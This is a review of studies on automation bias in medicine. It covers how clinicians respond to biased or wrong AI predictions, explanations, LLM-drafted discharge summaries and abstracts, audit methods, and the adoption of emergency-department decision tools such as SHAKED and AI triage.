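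Most participants were undergraduates recruited through coursework, and the twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would do. Participants also rated their concern without having to act on it, and they could not go to the bedside, where a patient's colour or breathing might have contradicted the prediction. Staff who monitor patients remotely cannot go to the bedside either, so the study may be a fair test of that job.

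### Biased predictions about respiratory failure

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have more than one of these. The treatments differ, so a wrong diagnosis can leave the true cause untreated.

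*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Participants read each patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three possible causes was. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

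A biased model is wrong for a consistent reason. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Real models can learn similar shortcuts from hospital records. For example, if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their diagnoses may treat being female as a sign of low risk.

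Without AI, participants' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. The harm from one biased prediction was therefore about as large as the benefit from four standard ones. If more than a fifth of a hospital's patients received biased predictions, its clinicians would on average do better without the program. This estimate assumes that all diagnostic errors are equally serious and that clinicians respond in the same way whatever the share of biased predictions.

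A prediction of pneumonia in an 85-year-old who is short of breath looks plausible. Pneumonia is common at that age, and even without AI the participants were wrong more than a quarter of the time. People can notice the error only by seeing many patients and finding that the model gives almost every old person the same diagnosis. A participant who saw three biased predictions had little chance of noticing, and an emergency doctor who sees a few such patients a week and seldom learns their final diagnoses might not do much better.

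### When the AI withholds its prediction

If clinicians cannot recognise wrong predictions, a program might withhold its lowest-confidence predictions. Engineers have usually evaluated this approach, called selective prediction, by assuming that clinicians who get no prediction decide exactly as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine states.

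Each participant diagnosed and treated three patients with respiratory failure without AI and then six with it. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw every prediction. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction, but still saw the predictions about other possible causes of the patient's respiratory failure. Before starting, these participants had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

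| Treatment decisions where the AI was likely to mislead | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatment was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

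They suggest that participants took the AI's silence as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though participants had confirmed that silence did not mean this. The conditions with a visible prediction may also have come to mind more easily. The medical students in the prescribing experiment similarly mistook the absence of an alert for a sign that a drug was safe. But participants always saw the patients without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the errors in both AI groups.

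Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among participants who had never used clinical decision support at work, and by two among those who had. Experience with such tools may teach clinicians what a missing prediction means. But the experienced group also contained more doctors, men and older people, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

The experiment probably overstated the benefit of selective prediction. The researchers knew the true diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real program would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and it would still show some wrong ones. Clinicians who had seen the program defer on other patients might trust those predictions more.

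### Why the rejection rates differ

The participants in this later experiment went against predictions that were likely to be wrong about half the time, whereas the Imperial doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses. About nine in ten of the predictions in the comparison were wrong, so a correct decision nearly always meant going against the AI. This difference alone does not show that the intensive care doctors were much less easily misled.

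Most of the gap in rejection rates comes from the difficulty of the cases. Without AI, participants got 38% of the treatment decisions about respiratory failure wrong, so many would have made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its prediction. Showing them the wrong prediction raised the share of wrong decisions by 12 percentage points, which is about 19% of the 62% that they would have got right by themselves. At Imperial, few doctors would have prescribed an extreme dose unprompted, so nearly all of the 17% of unsafe recommendations that they failed to stop can be put down to the AI. By this rough measure, wrong advice had a similar influence in both experiments.

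The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the Imperial figure comes from a hypothetical question about stopping a machine and the other comes from choices of treatment. The wording of the question may also have helped the Imperial doctors, since asking whether they would stop a treatment suggests that there may be a reason to stop it. Doctors seldom see such a question in hospital software.

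The Imperial doctors also had the advantage of having already prescribed their own doses. In the respiratory failure experiment, participants read about the patient but gave no answer before the prediction appeared, and the nursing students saw the prediction on the same display as the patient's data. In the alien medicine game, players under time pressure followed fewer bad recommendations when they had to answer first.

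Expertise probably played some part. In the 2025 respiratory failure experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among doctors, whose training is longer. But Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. The Imperial experiment cannot show whether expertise helped, because its participants were more specialised than those in the other experiments but also had the easiest errors to spot.

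| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice | Own answer first? | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care doctors | Extreme drug doses | Yes | Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations |
| Morey and colleagues | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | Misleading risk of an emergency | No | Judgement 96% to 120% worse than without AI |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2023 | 457 hospital clinicians | Biased diagnostic predictions | Not recorded | Accuracy 11.3 percentage points lower |
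| Jabbour and colleagues, 2025 | 259 hospital clinicians | Wrong diagnostic predictions | No | Correct treatment decisions fell from 62% to 50% |

### Explanations as a safeguard

American regulators have encouraged developers to show the reasoning behind an AI recommendation so that clinicians can review it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes how an explanation should, in theory, expose an error. The clinician reads the explanation for the unsafe advice, notices that the reasoning is faulty or finds nothing about the patient that would justify such unusual advice, and rejects it. The safeguard fails if the clinician does not read the explanation, does not understand it, or notices the flaw and follows the advice anyway.

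In the 2023 respiratory failure trial, half the participants received heatmaps that explained the model's prediction by highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it. When the model was biased by age, the heatmap could highlight areas of low bone density, a sign of old age that has nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician who understood this should have discounted the prediction.

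| Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left participants about four points less accurate than they were without AI. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap shows where a model found something but not what it inferred, so a clinician could mistake a bright patch over the ribs for a finding in the lung behind them.

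The annotations in the nurse study pointed to relevant vital signs and test results, which nurses can interpret without knowing anything about AI. However, they made little difference when a prediction was also shown. Participants followed inaccurate predictions even when the accompanying data did not support them. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations shown without a prediction helped and harmed in the same way as predictions, but to a lesser extent. One possible explanation is that marking certain data is itself a kind of advice, which can draw a nurse's attention away from the readings that matter.

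Nagendran and colleagues used the eye-tracking data from the 19 Imperial doctors to find out whether explanations helped them to reject unsafe doses. The screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the AI's own estimate
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death
- the five pieces of patient data that had influenced the recommendation most
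- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most during its training

If the doctors had used the explanations to detect errors, they should have studied them more closely when the advice was unsafe. They fixated on an explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. Most of the extra attention they gave the screen when the advice was unsafe went to the recommendation itself.

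The explanations could hardly have exposed the errors in any case, because the researchers kept the experiment simple by showing the same explanations for a patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The study therefore tests whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but not whether a good explanation would have helped them. Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of the four types were unrelated to how much they had looked at each. Hospital staff could therefore tell a survey that explanations are very useful even if the explanations had played no part in their decisions.

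Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-clinicians followed AI advice more when it came with an explanation, whether good or bad, apparently because they took the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Medical training seems to offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. In these experiments, explanations written by language models increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. People also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own view.

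Explanations can still sway doctors, however, when they look like evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that doctors who had first answered wrongly adopted a language model's correct answer 77% of the time when it cited a source that they judged to support it, compared with 34% when no cited source seemed to support it. Doctors who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer from the model 65% of the time with a supporting source, compared with 8% without one. Doctors were therefore only 12 percentage points more likely to accept good advice than bad when they saw a supporting source, compared with 26 points when they did not. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so some may have judged a source to be supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

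None of the three research teams put their participants under time pressure. A doctor with one minute for a patient has less chance to notice that a heatmap highlights bone instead of lung, or to read a cited article. But the doctor can still see at a glance that the program has given a reason.

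## Errors in AI-written text for emergency doctors

A doctor can accept or reject a dose or a risk score as a single claim, but a page drafted by a language model can contain dozens of claims, and one may be wrong while the others are right. Checking each claim against the patient's notes could use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined the errors that GPT-4, now an old model, made when summarising 100 adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Only a third of the summaries were free of errors. The model made up information (hallucinated) in 42% of the summaries, left out relevant information in 47%, and misstated something from the notes in 10%. Most errors could have done little harm. The average score for potential harm was 0.57 out of 7, and only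 three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm was possible. Newer models may make fewer errors, but doctors still have to check for them.

### Discharge summaries for children

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial from October 2026 that measured how many such errors doctors find. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from a standard template. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote drafts, which doctors reviewed before signing. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 59 with templates and 58 with AI drafts.

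Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed most of the statements that the child's notes did not support, but corrected few of the abbreviations the model had expanded wrongly.

| Type of error in the AI drafts | Errors | Removed or corrected | Left in the final record | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 16 | 27% |

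With only 22 errors of each type, the true rates could plausibly be from 60% to 95% for additions and 11% to 50% for abbreviations. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence would be somewhat weaker if a few doctors or drafts accounted for many of the errors.

Many medical abbreviations have more than one meaning. Suppose a doctor listens to a wheezing child's chest and writes "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, and an AI model expands this to "bowel sounds normal" in its draft. The mistake is easy to miss because doctors also record bowel sounds, the phrase appears where the doctor expects a finding, and it may even be true of this child. The draft no longer contains the abbreviation, so the doctor has to remember what it stood for or go back to the notes. Showing the original abbreviation beside its expansion would make this check much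 quicker.

An unsupported addition is easier to spot because it brings in something new. If the draft mentions a penicillin allergy that nobody discussed, a doctor who has just spoken to the parents can notice this without opening the notes. A doctor who takes over at the end of a shift and signs a colleague's summary wasn't part of that conversation and would probably miss more additions.

Doctors may also have removed some unsupported additions only because they seemed unnecessary while shortening the draft, so the 82% could overstate how many additions they noticed. They are unlikely to have corrected a wrong expansion by accident. However, they may have noticed some wrong expansions and left them because they seemed harmless, in which case the 27% understates how many they noticed.

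Neither rate covers omissions, the most common fault in the summaries that Kornblith examined. Omissions may be even harder to catch, because nothing on the page prompts the doctor to check. The medical students in the prescribing experiment seldom looked up an unsafe drug when the system had failed to flag it. In Kornblith's study, omissions clustered in the patient's history and physical examination, while hallucinations and inaccuracies clustered in the plan for further care. A doctor with little time could therefore look for missing facts in the history and examination, and for false ones in the plan.

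None of the discrepancies remaining in the 117 final children's records was rated as seriously consequential. However, only 58 of those records began as AI drafts, and finding no serious errors in 58 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The AI drafts made no measurable difference to families' understanding, but the researchers assessed understanding by how well it agreed with the record, so this result cannot be used to judge whether the record itself was correct.

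### False claims in research summaries

A doctor reading an AI-written summary of research cannot check it against their memory of a patient. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a study of 20 doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each doctor read four research abstracts written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Half made accurate claims, and half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations.

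The doctors said they would act on 54 of the 80 abstracts they judged (68%). These were 31 of the 40 with accurate claims and 23 of the 40 with false ones. If declining to act counts as judging an abstract to be wrong, the doctors judged 43% of the false abstracts to be wrong (*d* in the formula for perceived errors) and 23% of the accurate ones (*f*).

At these rates, a doctor's willingness to act on an abstract is only weak evidence that it is true. If 95% of the AI summaries a doctor reads are accurate, about 96% of those the doctor chooses to act on would be accurate, which is hardly better than acting on all of them. The study was also too small to rule out that the doctors could not tell true abstracts from false ones at all.

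The doctors were more willing to act on abstracts that they rated highly for accuracy, precision and structure. Their ratings for grammar made no difference, perhaps because language models seldom make grammatical mistakes. The study does not establish Yesil's conclusion that polished writing misled the doctors, because the same doctors rated the abstracts and decided whether to act on them. An abstract may have seemed accurate and well organised because its conclusion already appealed to them.

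Perceived accuracy was a poor guide to actual accuracy. True abstracts received an average accuracy rating of 3.15 and false ones 2.88, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratings for structure were almost identical, at 3.23 and 3.20.

An abstract with a false claim could also make other wrong advice more convincing, by serving as the kind of supporting source that led doctors in the previous section to give up correct answers. The German study measured only doctors' intentions, so it cannot show how often they would check the original research before treating a patient.

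### Wrong diagnoses and training in AI

Hospitals could try to prevent such mistakes by teaching doctors how language models fail. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all received such training, in a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

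The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes per case. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference sources. Half received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

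| Physicians' performance across all six cases | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group had unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, physicians chose the correct diagnosis about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong, compared with 90.5% for those who received the original advice. By this estimate, the errors made physicians miss the correct diagnosis in almost three more cases out of ten, though they still reached it in most.

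Part of that loss may come from the physicians not getting correct advice rather than from the errors misleading them. The trial cannot separate the two because it had no group working without AI. If physicians alone would have diagnosed 75% of the cases correctly, for example, the original advice raised that figure by about 15 points and the wrong advice lowered it by about 13. The trial also had no untrained group. Physicians can follow wrong advice even after 20 hours of training, but they might have followed more of it without the training.

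*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) includes this trial among nine studies chosen for close appraisal. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The review also describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently made little use of the model's correct answers. Training that only made doctors more suspicious of AI could therefore lead them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

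### Signatures and counts of edits

In the paediatric trial, doctors reviewed all 58 AI drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors in the table stayed in the final records. A doctor's signature shows that they took responsibility for a document, but not how closely they read it or how many errors they missed. Yet hospitals often treat a signature as proof that someone has checked an AI draft, and legal rules on AI advice also rely on human review.

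The share of drafts that doctors edited does not show how many errors they caught. The doctors edited 48 drafts (83%), a share close to the detection rate for additions, but they corrected only 24 of the 44 errors. In at least half of the edited drafts, they must therefore have made only other changes, such as rewording a sentence or adding a missing detail.

The number of corrections depends on both the number of errors and the share that doctors notice. A doctor who makes three corrections may have missed one error out of four, or seven out of ten. If corrections fall, the model may have improved or doctors may have become less careful.

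*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* treats a lower rate of editing as a sign of quality. Physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital admissions, changing an average of 31.5% of the text in those written by a model and 44.8% in those written by other physicians. The model's accounts may have been better, but the physicians would also have made fewer changes if the model's errors were harder to spot.

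Physicians can make an AI draft worse by editing it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an experiment in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases, with and without drafts from a language model. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the edited notes scored higher on a five-point scale than the physicians' own notes for correctness (4.38 vs. 4.20) and completeness (4.23 vs. 4.03). But the unedited drafts were rated even more complete (4.34). The physicians had apparently cut information that the raters considered relevant, and anyone who simply counted edits would mistake those cuts for careful review.

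Approval rates have a similar weakness. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study in which 12 doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing whether AI or a clinician had written them. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. This is good evidence that the doctors found the AI summaries more acceptable. But if they overlooked wrong expansions as often as the doctors in the paediatric trial did, they would have approved most of the summaries that contained one.

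Doctors' feedback on AI-written text can't be used to measure what share of errors they catch, because they can report only the errors they notice. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a study of 384 discharges in which physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. Such feedback can still reveal obvious faults and missing details.

### An audit of the draft, the final record and the facts

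Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the model's unedited drafts with the final records. This comparison alone shows what doctors changed but not whether the changes were right. Checking only the final record against the facts would show which errors remain, but not how many the doctors caught or whether the model made the remaining ones. To measure how well doctors detect the model's errors, an audit has to compare the draft, the final record and the facts.

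The hospital would save each draft before anyone edits it. Reviewers who had not treated the patient would check the draft against the original notes, prescriptions and test results, and list every error by type and possible harm. They would do this before seeing the final record, so that the doctor's edits could not influence which errors they found. They would then check whether each error remained in the final record and whether that record contained new ones.

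| In the draft | In the final record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Corrected or removed | Error caught |
| False statement | Still false | Error missed |
| Important fact missing | Added | Omission caught |
| Important fact missing | Still missing | Omission missed |
| Correct and important statement | Made false or removed | Harmful edit |

Reviewers should calculate the error detection rate separately for each type of error. In the paediatric trial, doctors detected 82% of unsupported additions and 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations, which gave a combined rate of 55%. If a new version of the model made fewer unsupported additions but just as many wrong expansions, the combined rate would fall even if doctors read as carefully as before.

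Researchers have already carried out parts of such an audit. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) traced text from AI drafts into the final discharge letters at a Dutch hospital, where staff had generated 379 summaries in practice. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) offers a method for checking AI summaries against their sources and judging how dangerous the errors are. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, a London company with a commercial interest in such tools.

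*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* compared documents doctors wrote from scratch, model drafts they edited, and the same drafts unedited. Seventeen eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital prepared discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Editing a discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one, a difference that could be due to chance, and editing a referral took longer than writing one. If careful review takes as long as writing, a busy doctor has a strong reason to review less carefully.

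Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, three human experts checked facts against summaries of cancer research. Their agreement was only 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A panel of five language models also checked the facts, some of which the researchers had altered. The models' scores fell less for subtle alterations than for severe ones, so subtle changes were harder for them to detect. An audit using models could therefore miss the same plausible substitutions that doctors miss. Two people should check each draft independently, and the doctor who wrote an ambiguous abbreviation should say what it meant.

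A reliable audit would need more than the 58 drafts in the paediatric trial. To estimate how often doctors detect a given type of error to within about ten percentage points, reviewers would need around 96 errors of that type. The trial found 22 wrong expansions, so at the same rate an audit would need about 250 drafts. To find out whether doctors miss more errors under pressure, it would need about 250 drafts from busy shifts and another 250 from quiet ones.

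## Emergency department tools in live use

Doctors have to write discharge summaries anyway, so they have a reason to open an AI draft, but they can more easily ignore a program that only gives advice. Doctors at an Israeli hospital used one such program less and less over four weeks, although reviewers found almost all its advice sound. In three American emergency departments, a triage program became part of how nurses assessed each arriving patient.

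### SHAKED in two parallel units

SHAKED is a decision support system that combines several large language models. Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, developed it for its own emergency departments. According to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), SHAKED analyses each patient's history and test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and advises who needs a scan and how urgently. It also alerts doctors to patients who may soon get worse and answers questions about a patient's file.

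Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a trial of SHAKED published in *Nature Medicine*. Over four weeks, the researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department. Doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, while those in the other worked as usual. Syfrah (2025) reproduces what appears to be the trial's registration, which classes the study as observational. Patients and staff in the two units may therefore have differed in ways that affected the results.

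Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. With a sample of 100, the true share of appropriate outputs could be as low as about 95%. Appropriate advice can also be useless, such as a suggestion to record an ECG for a man with chest pain whose doctor would have done so anyway.

Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations with specialists took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077). That P value implies a plausible range from about 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer. These figures cover all patients in the unit, including those whose doctors never opened the program. If doctors used it for half their patients and saved 20 minutes each time, the average saving would be ten minutes.

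SHAKED's developers have made larger claims. According to Technion UK, they told the press in July 2026 that SHAKED had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The figures came from six months of use and included the children's emergency department, but the developers did not describe a comparison group.

### The decline within a shift and the decline over four weeks

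Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Yesil calls this measure "clinician adoption", which could mean the share of doctors who used the program or the share of patients for whom they opened it. Doctors also became less likely to open it as a shift went on, with each extra hour multiplying the odds by 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a doctor has a 50% chance of opening the program at the start of a shift, the odds are 1. They are multiplied by 0.72 each hour, so after one hour the chance is 0.72 / 1.72, or 42%. After six hours the odds are 0.72⁶, or about 0.14, and the chance is about 12%. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 0.72 puts the six-hour chance between 5% and 25%.

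| Hours on shift | Doctor who starts at 50% | Doctor who starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 34% | 67% |
| 4 | 21% | 52% |
| 6 | 12% | 36% |
| 8 | 7% | 22% |

The calculation assumes that each hour has the same effect. In practice, use might hold steady for several hours and then drop sharply.

Fatigue during shifts cannot by itself explain why use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks, although Yesil writes that it "directly drove" the fall. If doctors had begun every shift as willing to use the program as they were on the first day, use would have fallen during each shift and recovered by the next, and the fourth week would have looked like the first. Something must have changed between the first week and the last, such as what doctors thought of the program, how busy they were or who was working. The odds of use fell as much over the four weeks as they did over about five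 hours of a shift.

### Why doctors stopped opening it

Several explanations are plausible, and some of them fit one decline better than the other.

| Possible reason | Could it explain the fall within shifts? | Could it explain the fall over four weeks? | What researchers would need to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Yes | Only if tiredness built up from week to week | Doctors' tiredness at several points in each shift |
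| Crowding | Yes, if the department filled up during shifts | Only if the department became busier over the month | Number of patients per doctor, hour by hour |
| Novelty wearing off | Hardly | Yes | Use by doctors who start later |
| Extra clicks | Yes, if tired or busy doctors mind them more | Yes, once curiosity no longer outweighs the effort | Use of a version that opens by itself |
| Little benefit | Yes, if fewer new decisions remain late in a shift | Yes, as doctors learn what the program offers | How often the advice changes a doctor's plan |
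| Lost trust | Only if trust recovers before the next shift | Yes | Repeated ratings of trust |

Yesil attributes the findings to fatigue and crowding, but the results in the summary relate use to hours on shift and include no measure of fatigue, crowding, effort or trust. Hours on shift are a poor substitute for measuring fatigue or crowding. In the German intensive care unit described in the first section, decision fatigue barely rose during the day, and doctors were busiest at the start of a shift.

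A doctor's tasks also change during a shift. Early on, the doctor may be diagnosing several new patients, and later mostly waiting for results, arranging beds and handing over. A program that suggests diagnoses is less useful by then, even to a doctor who is neither tired nor rushed.

Emergency doctors may also see little benefit for themselves. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, a researcher played an automated system that gave emergency physicians diagnostic suggestions. The physicians tended not to see themselves as the kind of clinician who would benefit. Fujimori, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance, Barriers, and Facilitators to Implementing Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Systems*, had 14 Japanese physicians try a program that warned of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. On a five-point scale, the physicians rated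 it highly for being easy to learn (4.5) and useful (4.07), but lower for helping them work faster (3.14) and for their intention to use such a system in the next three months (3.43).

A fall in use does not by itself show that trust has fallen. Doctors can stop opening a program they trust because they already know what to do, and they might keep opening one they distrust out of curiosity or because the head of department expects it. Among the trauma clinicians who ignored AI recommendations, some gave distrust as their reason, but others had decided before the advice arrived.

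Reviewers judged only about one in 100 of SHAKED's outputs inappropriate. If they were right, any loss of trust among doctors probably didn't come from noticing many real errors. The program could have seemed much worse only if doctors mistook many of its correct suggestions for errors.

The researchers could have checked whether trust fell by asking doctors to rate their trust in the program every few days, including doctors who had stopped opening it. Ratings from continuing users alone could stay high or even rise as doubters dropped out.

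### Higher use for radiology consultations

Use of SHAKED also varied by task, and the odds of a doctor using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63). If this effect combines with that of time on shift, a doctor whose chance of opening the program had fallen to 12% after six hours would have a 29% chance of opening it for a radiology consultation. That increase would offset the decline from a little over three hours on shift.

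Yesil thinks doctors saved the program for complex decisions, where it was most worth the effort. SHAKED's role in decisions about scans suggests a more specific reason. Patients can wait hours for a scan, according to Technion UK, and the program recommends whether a scan is necessary and which patients should go first. A doctor who wants an urgent scan also has to convince another department, and a recommendation that sets out the patient's history and test results might help. In *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure Risk Stratification Tool*, emergency clinicians said they used decision support when it helped with a particular management problem, and stressed that the consulting services had to agree with its recommendations.

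The radiology result suggests that a general loss of trust is not the only explanation, because doctors who had stopped trusting the program altogether would have had little reason to open it for scans. Their trust may still have fallen selectively, leaving them with more trust in its advice on imaging than on treatment. Patients who need scans also tend to be harder to diagnose, and their doctors may have time to open the program while they wait for the radiologist to answer.

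### A triage suggestion for every patient

American triage nurses commonly rate each arriving patient on a scale from 1, the most urgent, to 5. *What if AI ran ER triage? (2025)* describes Taylor and colleagues' study of an AI program that suggests this rating. Three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States began using the program at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before each department's start with the 180 days after.

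*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that suggests a triage level to the nurse. It uses information that nurses already collect on arrival, such as age, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems, to estimate the patient's risk of three outcomes: death in hospital or a need for intensive care, emergency surgery within 12 hours, and hospital admission. A high enough risk of either of the first two leads to level 1 or 2, and the chance of admission separates levels 3, 4 and 5. The suggested level appears within seconds in the software the nurse is already using, with the reasons in ordinary language. The nurse indicates agreement or disagreement and then assigns a level, which can differ from the suggestion.

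| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency (levels 1 and 2) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Middle (level 3) | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Low urgency (levels 4 and 5) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Visits, excluding patients who left early | 81,464 | 89,259 |

Nurses moved many patients out of the middle level, where waits are longest. A patient assigned level 4 instead of 3 can often go straight to a fast-track area, where they do not need a bed. After adjusting for other factors, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 minutes of the shorter stay to the program. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra space or staff.

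Taylor and colleagues found that nurses with the program identified more of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, so the faster triage does not seem to have come from underrating sick patients. High-urgency patients who needed critical care reached it more than two hours sooner. Chest pain became more common among patients whom nurses rated as low urgency, and shortness of breath became more common among those they rated as high urgency. The man with chest pain in the first section might be one of the patients who received a lower urgency rating. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the department, so they could not tell whether any of them later came to harm.

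The comparison also has no parallel group without AI. Seasons, staffing and the pandemic could have affected the figures, though one event is less likely to explain the change at all three hospitals because they started using the AI at different times. Some of Levin's co-authors work for Danaher, a medical diagnostics company.

### Nurses who agreed more often

Nurses who often agreed with the program generally performed better than the program alone, and nurses who seldom agreed always performed worse than it. Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may have been better at triage to begin with, so these results don't show that nurses should agree with the program more often.

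As a simplified example, suppose the program correctly sorts 80% of patients into high and low risk, and its mistakes are unrelated to the nurses' mistakes. A nurse who is right about 90% of patients will agree with it 74% of the time, because the nurse and the program are both right about 72% of patients and both wrong about 2%. A nurse who is right about 60% will agree with it 56% of the time. The better nurse agrees more often even if neither nurse looks at the program's suggestions.

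Accepting every suggestion cannot explain the high-agreement nurses' results either, because a nurse who did that would only match the program. To do better, nurses had to overrule it more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

### Differences in design and workflow

Triage nurses were about as busy as the doctors at Rambam. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* notes that they must assign a triage level within minutes of a patient's arrival, when they have the least time and information. A heavy workload therefore does not always make staff abandon AI advice.

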